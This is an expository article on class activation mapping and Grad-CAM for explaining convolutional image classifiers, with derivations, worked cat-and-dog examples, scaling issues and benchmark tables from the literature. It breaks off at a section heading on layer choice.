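# Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM: locating the image regions behind a convolutional network's decision

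## What a class heat map is and which parts of a network it uses

Class activation mapping (CAM) and its generalization, gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier. Each produces a heat map, which is a coarse grid of numbers enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it in color. High values mark the regions that raised the classifier's score for one chosen class. Both methods work on convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image recognition when CAM appeared in 2015.

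*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with a photograph of a dog and a cat. The network classifies images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and both "boxer" and "tiger cat" fit this picture. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" shows which regions raise the score for that class. It covers the cat and leaves out the dog, while the map for "boxer" does the reverse. A method is class-discriminative if its map changes with the class in this way when the photograph and network stay the same.

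A class heat map shows which regions of the image the network used as evidence for a class. If the network had learned to recognize cats by the sofas they lie on, a correct map for "tiger cat" would mark the sofa, so a map that marks the cat is not necessarily correct.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network turns an image into scores through a stack of layers. The working part of a convolutional layer is the filter, a small block of learned numbers, or weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of its input, multiplies the two number by number and adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats the step on the next patch. The sums form a grid. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then keeps every positive number in the grid and replaces every negative one with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the result at position $(i,j)$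 for filter $k$ as

$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^{T} x_{i,j},\, 0),$$

where $w_k$ holds the filter's weights and $x_{i,j}$ is the patch centered on that position. The finished grid is a feature map and each number in it is an activation. Every filter has its own channel, so a layer with 256 filters produces 256 feature maps of equal size.

Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers. The maps get smaller because some filters move two positions at a time and because max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) list the sizes for their network, GoogLeNet, in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. An image of 224×224 pixels becomes 64 feature maps of 112×112 after the first layer and 1,024 feature maps of 7×7 at the end of the convolutional part. Each cell in the 7×7 maps corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels in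 the image.

Each cell depends on more of the image than its own block. The receptive field of an activation is the whole area of the image that can affect it, and this area grows with every layer. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues measured how much of this area matters in practice. For each channel, they took the images that activated it most, covered each image with an 11×11-pixel patch at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last pooling layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, the architecture allows a receptive field 195 pixels wide, but the measured width averaged about 70. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) also showed, through theory and experiment, that influence falls off from the center roughly along a Gaussian curve and is concentrated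 in a fraction of the receptive field. It is therefore reasonable to stretch a small grid over a photograph and match each cell to the pixels beneath it, though only approximately, because pixels well outside a cell's block can contribute to its brightness.

Between the last convolutional layer and the scores lies the head. In AlexNet and in VGG-16, a deeper network from 2014 that many of the experiments on heat maps use, the head consists of fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The end product is one number per class, the class score $S_c$, also called the logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

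$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{d} e^{S_d}}.$$

CAM and Grad-CAM explain a class's score before the softmax turns it into a probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images to suit a class: a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, and both score 4, so each has a probability of 50%. If the dog's score drops to 2, the probability of "cat" rises to 88%, even though the cat's score hasn't changed. A map of what raised the probability would mix evidence for the cat with the absence of evidence for the dog.

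The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the change in the score per small change in that activation, with the other activations in the layer held fixed. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. A negative gradient means that raising the activation slightly lowers the score. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all activations in one pass backward from the score. Because a class score is a highly non-linear function of the image, the gradient is a straight-line approximation that holds only near the image in question, and it may not predict how the score would change if an activation were removed entirely.

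### Why the last convolutional layer

A heat map could in principle start from any layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional one because they expected it to offer the "best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". The claim about spatial information follows from the architecture. A convolutional layer keeps its activations on a grid whose positions correspond to places in the image, and a fully connected layer has no such grid. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network whose head begins by flattening 256 feature maps of 6×6 into a single list of 9,216 numbers. The next layer can still weight an activation by its original position, but its own outputs and those of later layers don't correspond to places in the image, so they can't be laid over it.

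Zeiler and Fergus supplied some of the first evidence for the claim about semantics. They projected the strongest activations of individual feature maps back to pixels and compared the five convolutional layers. Feature maps in the second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with color, and those in the third responded to textures such as mesh. Some in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, while those in the fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

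Selvaraju and colleagues describe what the last layer detects as "object parts", which is slightly inaccurate because its channels match more classes of whole object than kinds of part. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It compared the areas where each channel was most active with the output of a separate program that outlines objects, parts, materials and colors. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object and 22 kinds of part. The number of parts was highest two layers earlier, where the channels matched 25 kinds of part and 28 classes of object. The matches are approximate. The areas marked by the channel labeled "airplane" overlapped the outlined airplanes by 9% (the shared area divided by the combined area), though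 a simple threshold on the same channel's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bau and colleagues also switched channels off, which bears more directly on heat maps. For each scene class they silenced the 20 channels that mattered most to it, and the network's accuracy at telling that class from the rest fell to 53.0% on average, close to the 50% of a coin toss. Silencing the other 492 instead cost only 3.6 percentage points. If a class really leans on a few channels out of hundreds, then giving each channel a single number for its importance to the class, as CAM and Grad-CAM both do, is a less drastic simplification than it sounds. (The experiment covers one network and scenes, not animals.)

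That number, the channel weight, is necessary because a feature map alone does not explain a class score. Zeiler and Fergus showed this by sliding a gray square across photographs and recording, at each position, the total activation in the strongest feature map of the last convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the probability depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the classification depended on a dog. Another feature map in the same layer responded to grass in the background. The head determines whether any of these features count for or against "tiger cat", so a class heat map must combine locations from the feature maps with weights from the head.

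### Pixel-level images and their weakness

By 2015 researchers had several ways of tracing a network's output back to individual pixels. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score for each pixel and displayed its largest absolute value across the three color channels. Because this drops the sign, a bright pixel is one where a small change would strongly affect the score, up or down. Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution, which runs the network's operations in reverse from a chosen activation to the image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two approaches into guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changing how the backward pass treats each ReLU. Guided backpropagation produces much sharper images, with clean outlines of eyes and fur, but Springenberg and colleagues noted that neither it nor deconvolution computes a true gradient.

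These pixel-level images show finer detail than a 7×7 or 14×14 grid can. A coarse map can show that the cat matters without showing whether its stripes or its ears led the network to label it a tiger cat. But the pixel-level images were criticized for hardly changing with the class. In a short companion paper to *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) called the guided backpropagation images for "boxer" and "tiger cat" indistinguishable, since both images highlighted both animals.

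In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this complaint more systematically on AlexNet. Every backward method reuses information from the forward pass, such as which ReLUs were active and which position won each round of max pooling. They kept that information fixed and started the backward pass from the most active output, then from another output chosen at random, and then from a random mixture of all outputs. The resulting images barely differed, least of all when the backward pass started deep in the network. This held for plain gradients, deconvolution and a close relative of guided backpropagation. They concluded that the forward-pass information largely determines the image, which will show whatever object is in the foreground. They compared only a few representative images by eye, and gradients that look alike can still differ numerically, but a difference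 too small to see does little to explain why the network's output was "cat" and not "dog".

Zeiler and Fergus's gray square can produce a separate map for each class, because one can record the probability of any class as the square moves. However, this takes a lot of computation, since the network has to process the image again for every position of the square.

### From average pooling to Grad-CAM

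Lin and colleagues introduced global average pooling in 2013 to reduce overfitting, and it later made it possible to produce class-specific maps with little computation. Fully connected layers have many weights and tend to overfit, which means they fit the training images at the expense of new ones. Lin and colleagues replaced them with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average over all positions. Their network ended in one feature map per class, and the averages went straight into the softmax. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, its error was 10.41%, against 10.88% for the best version with a fully connected layer. They also printed the final feature maps next to the photographs and observed that the strongest activations lay roughly where the object was. These feature maps already worked as class heat maps, though they were not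 called that.

GoogLeNet, which followed in 2014, averages each of its 1,024 final feature maps and passes the averages through one linear layer to produce 1,000 class scores. Szegedy and colleagues reported that switching to average pooling raised accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. They described the extra linear layer as mostly a convenience for adapting the network to other sets of labels. That layer has one weight for each pair of feature map and class, and CAM would need these weights.

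In *Is object localization for free?*, Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015) located objects with a network trained on images labeled only with lists of what they contained. The network computed a score for each class at every position and kept the highest, an operation called global max pooling. The position of the maximum served as a guess at the object's location. On the Pascal VOC 2012 benchmark, this method reached an average precision of 74.5%, close to the 74.8% of R-CNN, a detector trained with boxes around the objects. Always guessing the center of the image gave 50.9%. The method found a point on the object, not its full extent, and the point tended to fall on a distinctive part, such as an airplane's propeller.

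The group that had measured the receptive fields introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), posted in December 2015 and published at a conference in 2016. They returned to average pooling, arguing that max pooling rewards a network for finding one telling part of an object, whereas average pooling rewards it for finding all of them. Their map is the sum of the last feature maps, each multiplied by the weight that links its average to the class score. The method requires a head made of global average pooling and a single linear layer, so explaining a network like VGG-16 meant replacing its fully connected layers with this head and retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues posted Grad-CAM in October 2016 and published it in 2017. It computes the channel weights from gradients, so it works with any head that allows backpropagation,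 without changing or retraining the network.

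## Computing a class activation map in a network with global average pooling

CAM uses only the last feature maps and the weights of the final linear layer, both of which the network already uses to classify an image. The method is a single rearrangement of the formula for the class score.

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions in the grid, which is 49 for a 7×7 grid. After global average pooling, the linear layer multiplies each feature map's average by the weight $w^c_k$ that links channel $k$ to class $c$. It then adds up the products, plus a constant $b_c$ called the bias, which is the same for every image:

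$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) + b_c.$$

In this form the network averages over positions first and combines the channels afterwards. Both steps are sums, and the weight of a channel is the same at every position, so the order makes no difference to the result. Combining the channels first gives

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} + b_c, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

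The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map for class $c$, and its average is the class score without the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on classification, and they wrote the pooling step as a sum, so the values in their map add up to the class score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, keep the average, as above. The factor $1/Z$ does not change the picture, because software rescales the map for display.

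The rearrangement can also be built into the network. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) turn the linear layer into a convolutional layer with 1×1 filters and place it before the pooling step. The network then produces one complete map per class before computing the scores, and the user picks the map of interest. The predictions stay the same, and the additional memory is negligible. The resulting network resembles the design of Lin and colleagues, in which the last layer had one feature map per class from the start.

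### A worked example

Take a network with two classes, cat and dog, whose last convolutional layer has two channels and a grid of 2×2. For some photograph the feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Channel 1 responds to something at the top left and channel 2 to something at the bottom right. Their averages are 1 and 0.5. The weights are $(2, -1)$ for cat and $(-1, 3)$ for dog, and both biases are zero, so the scores are

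$$S_{\text{cat}} = 2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 0.5 = 1.5, \qquad S_{\text{dog}} = -1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The softmax turns them into probabilities of 73% for cat and 27% for dog. Applying the same weights to the whole feature maps gives the two class activation maps:

$$M^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

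The cat map adds up to 6, and dividing by the four positions gives the cat score, 1.5. The dog map adds up to 2, so the dog score is 0.5.

Each cell's value, divided by the number of cells, is the amount that position adds to the class score. If all activations at the top left were zero, the cat score would fall by 8/4 = 2, from 1.5 to −0.5. If those at the bottom right were zero, it would rise by 0.5, to 2. A gradient normally predicts only the effect of small changes, but because this head is linear, it also predicts the effect of removing the activations completely. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reaches the same result through game theory, treating the positions as players who jointly produce the score. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. With this head, a position adds the same amount in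 every order, so CAM gives the Shapley values of the raw score, up to the factor $1/Z$.

This exactness covers only the step from the feature maps to the score, not the step from pixels to feature maps, because each activation can depend on pixels far outside its own block. Mucsányi and colleagues compare CAM with segmentation networks, which label every pixel and also enlarge a coarse grid. Training corrects a segmentation network at every output pixel, so the network learns to predict labels for the pixels beneath each cell. A classifier with average pooling is corrected only on the average over all cells, so nothing forces an activation to stay above the object that caused it. Mucsányi and colleagues find that activations match the pixels beneath them well in practice, but they call the foundation of CAM "questionable".

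Both maps in the example use the same feature maps with different weights. Zhou and colleagues give another example, a photograph of a domed building in which the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat part below. They also ranked the channels of one network by their weights for each class. Channels that respond to dogs' faces and body fur ranked high for "Lakeland terrier". In a version trained on scenes, channels that respond to sofas, tables and fireplaces ranked high for "living room". The ranking describes the class in general, and a channel with a large weight adds nothing to the map of a photograph in which it is inactive.

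### Turning the map into a picture

To color the map, software has to bring its values into a fixed range. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, describe two common ways. Max scaling replaces negative values with zero and divides by the largest value. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. For the cat map they give

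$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both scalings lose information. Under max scaling, the bottom right looks as irrelevant as the two empty corners, although it lowers the cat score. Under min-max scaling, the empty corners get some color although they contribute nothing. Both scalings also set the largest value to 1, whether it was the cat map's 8 or the dog map's 6, so brightness can't be compared between maps. A class with a very low score can have a map as vivid as that of the top-scoring class. Mucsányi and colleagues add that a single extreme value can squeeze the others together until they look equally important.

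The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation. The network computed only one number per cell, so the smooth outlines of the colored patches come from the interpolation.

### A map of the raw score, not of the probability

The softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities as they were. The map is not so stable. Suppose we add $(-3, 0)$ to the weights of both classes in the example. The cat's weights become $(-1, -1)$ and the dog's become $(-4, 3)$. The scores are now −1.5 and −2.5. They still differ by 1, so the probabilities are still 73% and 27%, and because the change subtracts the same amount from both scores for any photograph, the new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every possible input. But the maps are now

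$$M^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} -16 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every nonzero value in the cat map is negative, so max scaling shows nothing. Min-max scaling sets the top-left cell, previously the brightest, to 0 and makes the two empty corners the brightest. Kim and colleagues point out that min-max scaling cancels a shift that is the same at every position, but this shift varies between positions. CAM thus explains a raw score, and two networks that classify identically can have different raw scores.

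Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove in general that adding the same quantity to every class score changes the gradients of the scores but not the probabilities or their gradients. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), they use this to manipulate Grad-CAM maps on VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score, which left all the probabilities unchanged. In their published examples, the Grad-CAM maps computed from raw scores moved to the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze, while the maps computed from probabilities did not move. Further training would not undo the change, because the training loss depends only on the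 probabilities.

That was deliberate tampering, and it is less clear how much the problem matters in untampered networks. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same observation about shifts and then asks why gradients look so orderly in practice if training does not constrain them. For the last layer's weights, part of the answer is probably weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training runs include. A component that all classes share increases this penalty without reducing the classification loss, so training tends to shrink it. I would not expect a shift as large as the one in the example to arise by accident, though the definition of CAM does not rule it out.

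One remedy is to compare classes. A shared shift adds the same grid to every class's map, so it cancels when one map is subtracted from another. In the example, cat minus dog is

$$M^{\text{cat}} - M^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & -8 \end{pmatrix}$$

both before and after the change. A map of the probability consists of such differences. Cai shows that replacing the score by the probability in Grad-CAM, which with this head gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, leads to

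$$P_c \sum_{d \neq c} P_d \,(M^c - M^d).$$

Each rival class $d$ counts in proportion to its probability $P_d$. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, the raw-score map for "tiger cat" also marked the boxer, while the probability map did not. But when the network is nearly certain, every $P_d$ is close to zero and the probability map fades. When ResNet-18 recognized an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, only the raw-score map marked the animal. For this reason Lerma and Lucas, who generally favor probabilities, accept that Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores. Cai adds the raw score to the logarithm of the probability, which keeps the map from fading but also brings back the dependence on shared shifts.

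Subtraction also helps when similar classes share much of their evidence. A raw-score map for one species of bird marks whatever raises its score, including features that raise the scores of related species just as much. Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016), in *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection*, measured how far such maps agree on photographs of 40 human actions. For each photograph, they drew one square window from the map of the correct action and another from the map of the highest-scoring wrong action. On average, the windows' shared area was 0.638 of their combined area. Some overlap is inevitable with windows of a fixed size, but the result fits their observation that the map for "writing on a book" marks hands and books in photographs of people reading. *Finer-CAM* (2025) suppresses shared features by comparing the chosen class with similar ones, and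 the user can adjust the strength of the comparison to see either the whole object or the details that distinguish it.

Kim and colleagues changed the network itself. They objected that the values in a CAM map have no clear meaning, because they do not add up to the class probability and the scaling steps play no part in training. In their alternative, CALM, each cell holds the probability that the class is correct and that the evidence for it lies at that position, so the cells add up to the class probability. In the results that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce, the training method that localized better lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5% to 70.4% but raised it on a benchmark of bird species from 70.6% to 71.8%.

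### Networks that already have the required head

CAM works directly on GoogLeNet and on two later, widely used families with the same kind of head, ResNet and DenseNet. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer produces 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 for a standard image, and the linear layer holds 2,048 weights for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To compute a map, one runs the image through the network once, saves the feature maps, multiplies each by its weight for the chosen class and adds the results. This requires no backward pass or retraining. The documentation of MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, applies CAM to a DenseNet and to a variant of ResNet. *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes mainstream classifiers as computing a map for every class and comparing the maps' averages, which is a literal reading of the rearranged formula.

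### Refitting AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet

AlexNet and VGG have fully connected layers instead, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild both networks. They removed everything after the last convolutional layer, including the max pooling layer, which left a 13×13 grid in AlexNet, after its fifth convolutional layer, and a 14×14 grid in VGG. Rosenfeld and Ullman note that keeping the pooling layer in VGG would have reduced the grid to 7×7. GoogLeNet did not need a new head, but Zhou and colleagues had found that a finer grid located objects better, so they removed its last convolutional blocks, which raised the grid from 7×7 to 14×14.

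They added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters of 3×3 to each shortened network, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer with a softmax. They continued training on the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, and training from scratch gave similar results. The rebuilt VGG has about 90% fewer parameters than the original, because most of VGG's weights are in its fully connected layers. It also accepts images of more shapes, because an average can be computed over a grid of any size. Rosenfeld and Ullman could therefore use photographs that were not square and obtain grids of 14×*n*.

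Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to reward a network more than max pooling does for finding more of an object. Suppose a channel has four cells, with an activation of 4 in the cell showing a cat's face and zero in the others. If the channel learns to respond equally strongly to the cat's flank in the next cell, its average doubles from 1 to 2, but its maximum stays at 4, so the score doesn't change under max pooling. This argument is an intuition, and it implies that average pooling also rewards a response to sofas if cats often lie on them. Zhou and colleagues tested it by training the shortened GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling. The two versions classified about equally well, but the one with average pooling located objects better.

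Average pooling also makes the map add up to the score. With max pooling, the score would depend on only one cell of each feature map, so a weighted sum of the whole maps would include many activations that didn't affect the score.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the changes increased classification error on the ImageNet validation images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

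| Network | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, original | 31.2 | 11.4 |
| VGG, rebuilt | 33.4 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet, original | 31.9 | 11.3 |
| GoogLeNet, rebuilt | 35.0 | 13.2 |
| GoogLeNet, rebuilt with max pooling | 35.6 | 13.9 |
| AlexNet, original | 42.6 | 19.5 |
| AlexNet, rebuilt | 51.1 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet, rebuilt with two more convolutional layers | 44.9 | 20.9 |

"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" reports that replacing the fully connected layers with global average pooling reduces accuracy by 1 to 2% in most cases. That roughly matches the rise in top-5 error for VGG and GoogLeNet, but their top-1 errors rose by 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points. AlexNet's top-1 error rose by 8.5 points, probably because it has only five convolutional layers and relied more on its fully connected ones. Adding two convolutional layers before the pooling step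 recovered most of AlexNet's lost accuracy, leaving its top-1 error 2.3 points above the original.

The original GoogLeNet already used average pooling, so the additional errors in these figures must come from the other changes, chiefly the removal of convolutional layers to produce a finer grid. Applying CAM to the original GoogLeNet loses no accuracy, but the map is only 7×7.

VGG and AlexNet do not have this option. Rebuilding them lowers their accuracy and also produces a different network, with a new last convolutional layer, a new head and retrained weights. The resulting map shows the evidence behind the rebuilt network's scores, not the original's. If the original VGG mistakes a cat for a dog, the rebuilt one may classify the same photograph correctly, or get it wrong because of a different part of the image.

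## Computing Grad-CAM in other convolutional networks

The original VGG-16 has no linear layer directly after averaged feature maps, so it has no weights that CAM could use. Selvaraju and colleagues instead average the gradients in each channel to get that channel's weight, then combine the feature maps as CAM does.

### The procedure

1. Choose a target score, normally the raw score $S_c$ of one class.
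2. Run the image forward through the network and save the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, after their ReLU. VGG-16 has 512 of them, each 14×14.
3. Backpropagate from the target score to these feature maps. The backward pass starts with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class. It produces one gradient per activation, which makes 100,352 numbers in VGG-16.
4. Average the gradients of each feature map over its $Z$ positions to get the channel weight:

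$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

5. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the products.
6. Apply a ReLU to the sum:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij},\, 0\right).$$

7. Scale the grid for display and enlarge it to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation.

Grad-CAM takes little compute because the backward pass can stop at the last convolutional layer. Cai computed Grad-CAM maps for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50 in 30 minutes. The method in *Score-CAM* (2019), which uses no gradients, took more than 32 hours on the same task. For each channel, it masks the image with the enlarged feature map, runs the network again and takes the channel weight from the resulting class score.

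The target class in step 1 doesn't have to be the correct one. When a network misclassifies an image, the map for the predicted class is often more informative. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 misclassified a tiger shark as a hammerhead, and the map for "hammerhead" marked only the tail. The maps for correctly classified photographs covered the whole body. A user might infer that the tail caused the error.

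A small example shows what changes when the head is not linear. Keep the two feature maps from the cat-and-dog example, with a 4 at the top left of channel 1 and a 2 at the bottom right of channel 2, but give the network a head with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max\left(\sum A^1 - \sum A^2 - 1,\, 0\right), \qquad h_2 = \max\left(\sum A^2 - 3,\, 0\right), \qquad S_{\text{cat}} = 3h_1 + 5h_2.$$

For this photograph $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the cat score is 3. Because $h_2$ is inactive, it passes no gradient back. Through $h_1$, every position in channel 1 receives a gradient of 3 and every position in channel 2 a gradient of −3. The channel weights are therefore $(3, -3)$, and the map before the ReLU is

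$$\begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & -6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In another photograph, channel 1 is zero everywhere and the activations of channel 2 add up to 4. Then $h_1$ is inactive, $h_2$ is active, and the weights become $(0, 5)$. CAM gives a channel the same weight for a class in every photograph, but Grad-CAM's weight for channel 2 changes sign between these two because the head uses the channel differently in each.

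The map no longer shows exactly how much each position adds to the score. If we set the activations at the bottom right to zero, the score rises by 6, from 3 to 9, as the map predicts. If we set those at the top left to zero, the map predicts a fall of 12, but the score falls only from 3 to 0 because $h_1$ switches off partway through the change. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weights as a "partial linearization" of the part of the network after the feature maps. In this example, the gradient is the same at every position of a channel. Where it varies, as in VGG-16, the averaging in step 4 can cause further errors and mark places that did not raise the score.

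### Why Grad-CAM agrees with CAM where both apply

A head made of global average pooling and one linear layer multiplies each activation $A^k_{ij}$ by $w^c_k/Z$ and adds up the products and the bias. The gradient of the class score is therefore

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

at every position. The average of $Z$ equal numbers is the number itself, so $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/Z$. Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights divided by the number of positions, and the map before the ReLU is $M^c/Z$. Scaling for display removes the factor. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this by way of the gradient for the pooled averages, and Draelos and Carin obtain the same gradient by substituting the pooling formula into the score.

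In the original cat-and-dog example, CAM's weights were $(2, -1)$ for cat and $(-1, 3)$ for dog, and the grid had four positions. Grad-CAM's weights are $(0.5, -0.25)$ and $(-0.25, 0.75)$, which give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{for cat and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{for dog}$$

before the ReLU. The entries add up to 1.5 and 0.5, the two class scores. After the ReLU and division by the largest value, the cat map has a 1 at the top left and the dog map a 1 at the bottom right, with zeros elsewhere. CAM with max scaling gives exactly these maps. With min-max scaling, CAM keeps some trace of the negative values, and the two methods produce different pictures.

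The proof also shows that averaging the gradients loses no information here. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that several refinements of Grad-CAM therefore make no difference when the explained layer feeds average pooling directly, as the last block of a ResNet does. One is Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

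### The final ReLU and other choices

The ReLU in step 6 is the only addition to CAM's method. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to show only what raises the class score, since they expected negative regions to belong to other classes. They tested this step and four other choices on ImageNet's localization benchmark, using one crop of each photograph. The top-1 localization error is the share of photographs for which the network's top-ranked class is wrong or the box drawn from the map fails the benchmark's test for locating the object.

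| Version of Grad-CAM | Top-1 localization error (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Absolute value of each gradient | 58.19 |
| Largest gradient of each feature map instead of the average | 59.96 |
| Guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU | 59.14 |
| Deconvolution's rule at each ReLU | 83.95 |

Roughly 30 points of every figure come from photographs that VGG-16 misclassifies, which no map could put right.

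Leaving out the final ReLU raises the error by 15.3 points. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to photographs with several classes, where the negative values belong to the other objects. Scaling may also contribute. The benchmark's box encloses the largest region above 15% of the map's maximum. If the software applied min-max scaling to maps with negative values, it would have raised the neutral background above zero. In the cat map, this scaling sets the two empty corners to 0.2, above the threshold of 0.15, so the box would cover the whole image.

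Some later methods apply a ReLU earlier, to the gradients or to each product of gradient and activation. Cai argues against this. Suppose one channel adds 3 to the score at some position and another subtracts 5. Together they lower the score by 2, so a ReLU after the sum correctly leaves the position dark, but a ReLU on each product would discard the −5 and show a 3. Cai compared the methods on the photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, with "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, as the target. This was the least likely class, and a good map for it should not concentrate on either animal. Cai concluded that the methods with an early ReLU tend to mark the foreground regardless of the class, which makes them good at finding objects but unreliable as explanations.

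Taking the absolute value of each gradient has the same weakness, yet it gives the lowest error in the table. In the cat-and-dog example, the cat's weights would change from $(0.5, -0.25)$ to $(0.5, 0.25)$, and the cat map would mark the dog as well. This hardly affects the measured error, because most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the maps looked slightly worse. They also report that guided backpropagation's rule, which passes back only positive signals at active units, lowered the error by half a point but made the maps less class-discriminative. Deconvolution's rule also passes back only positive signals but ignores which units were active, and it produced by far the highest error. Replacing the average gradient with the largest one changed the error by only 0.3 points, too little to show which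 is better.

More fundamentally, this error is a poor basis for choosing an explanation method because the network's evidence may lie outside the object, as with the cat and the sofa. Draelos and Carin therefore reject overlap with the object as a test of an explanation. All six versions in the table explain the same network, so the evidence is the same in every row. The benchmark measures how well each version locates objects, but not how closely it matches that evidence.

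The better argument for the final ReLU is that a user who wants to know what raised the cat's score does not need to see the regions that lowered it. This argument does not depend on the benchmark. But the ReLU hides information, and Cai suggests treating the map before the ReLU as the actual explanation.

### Which layer to use

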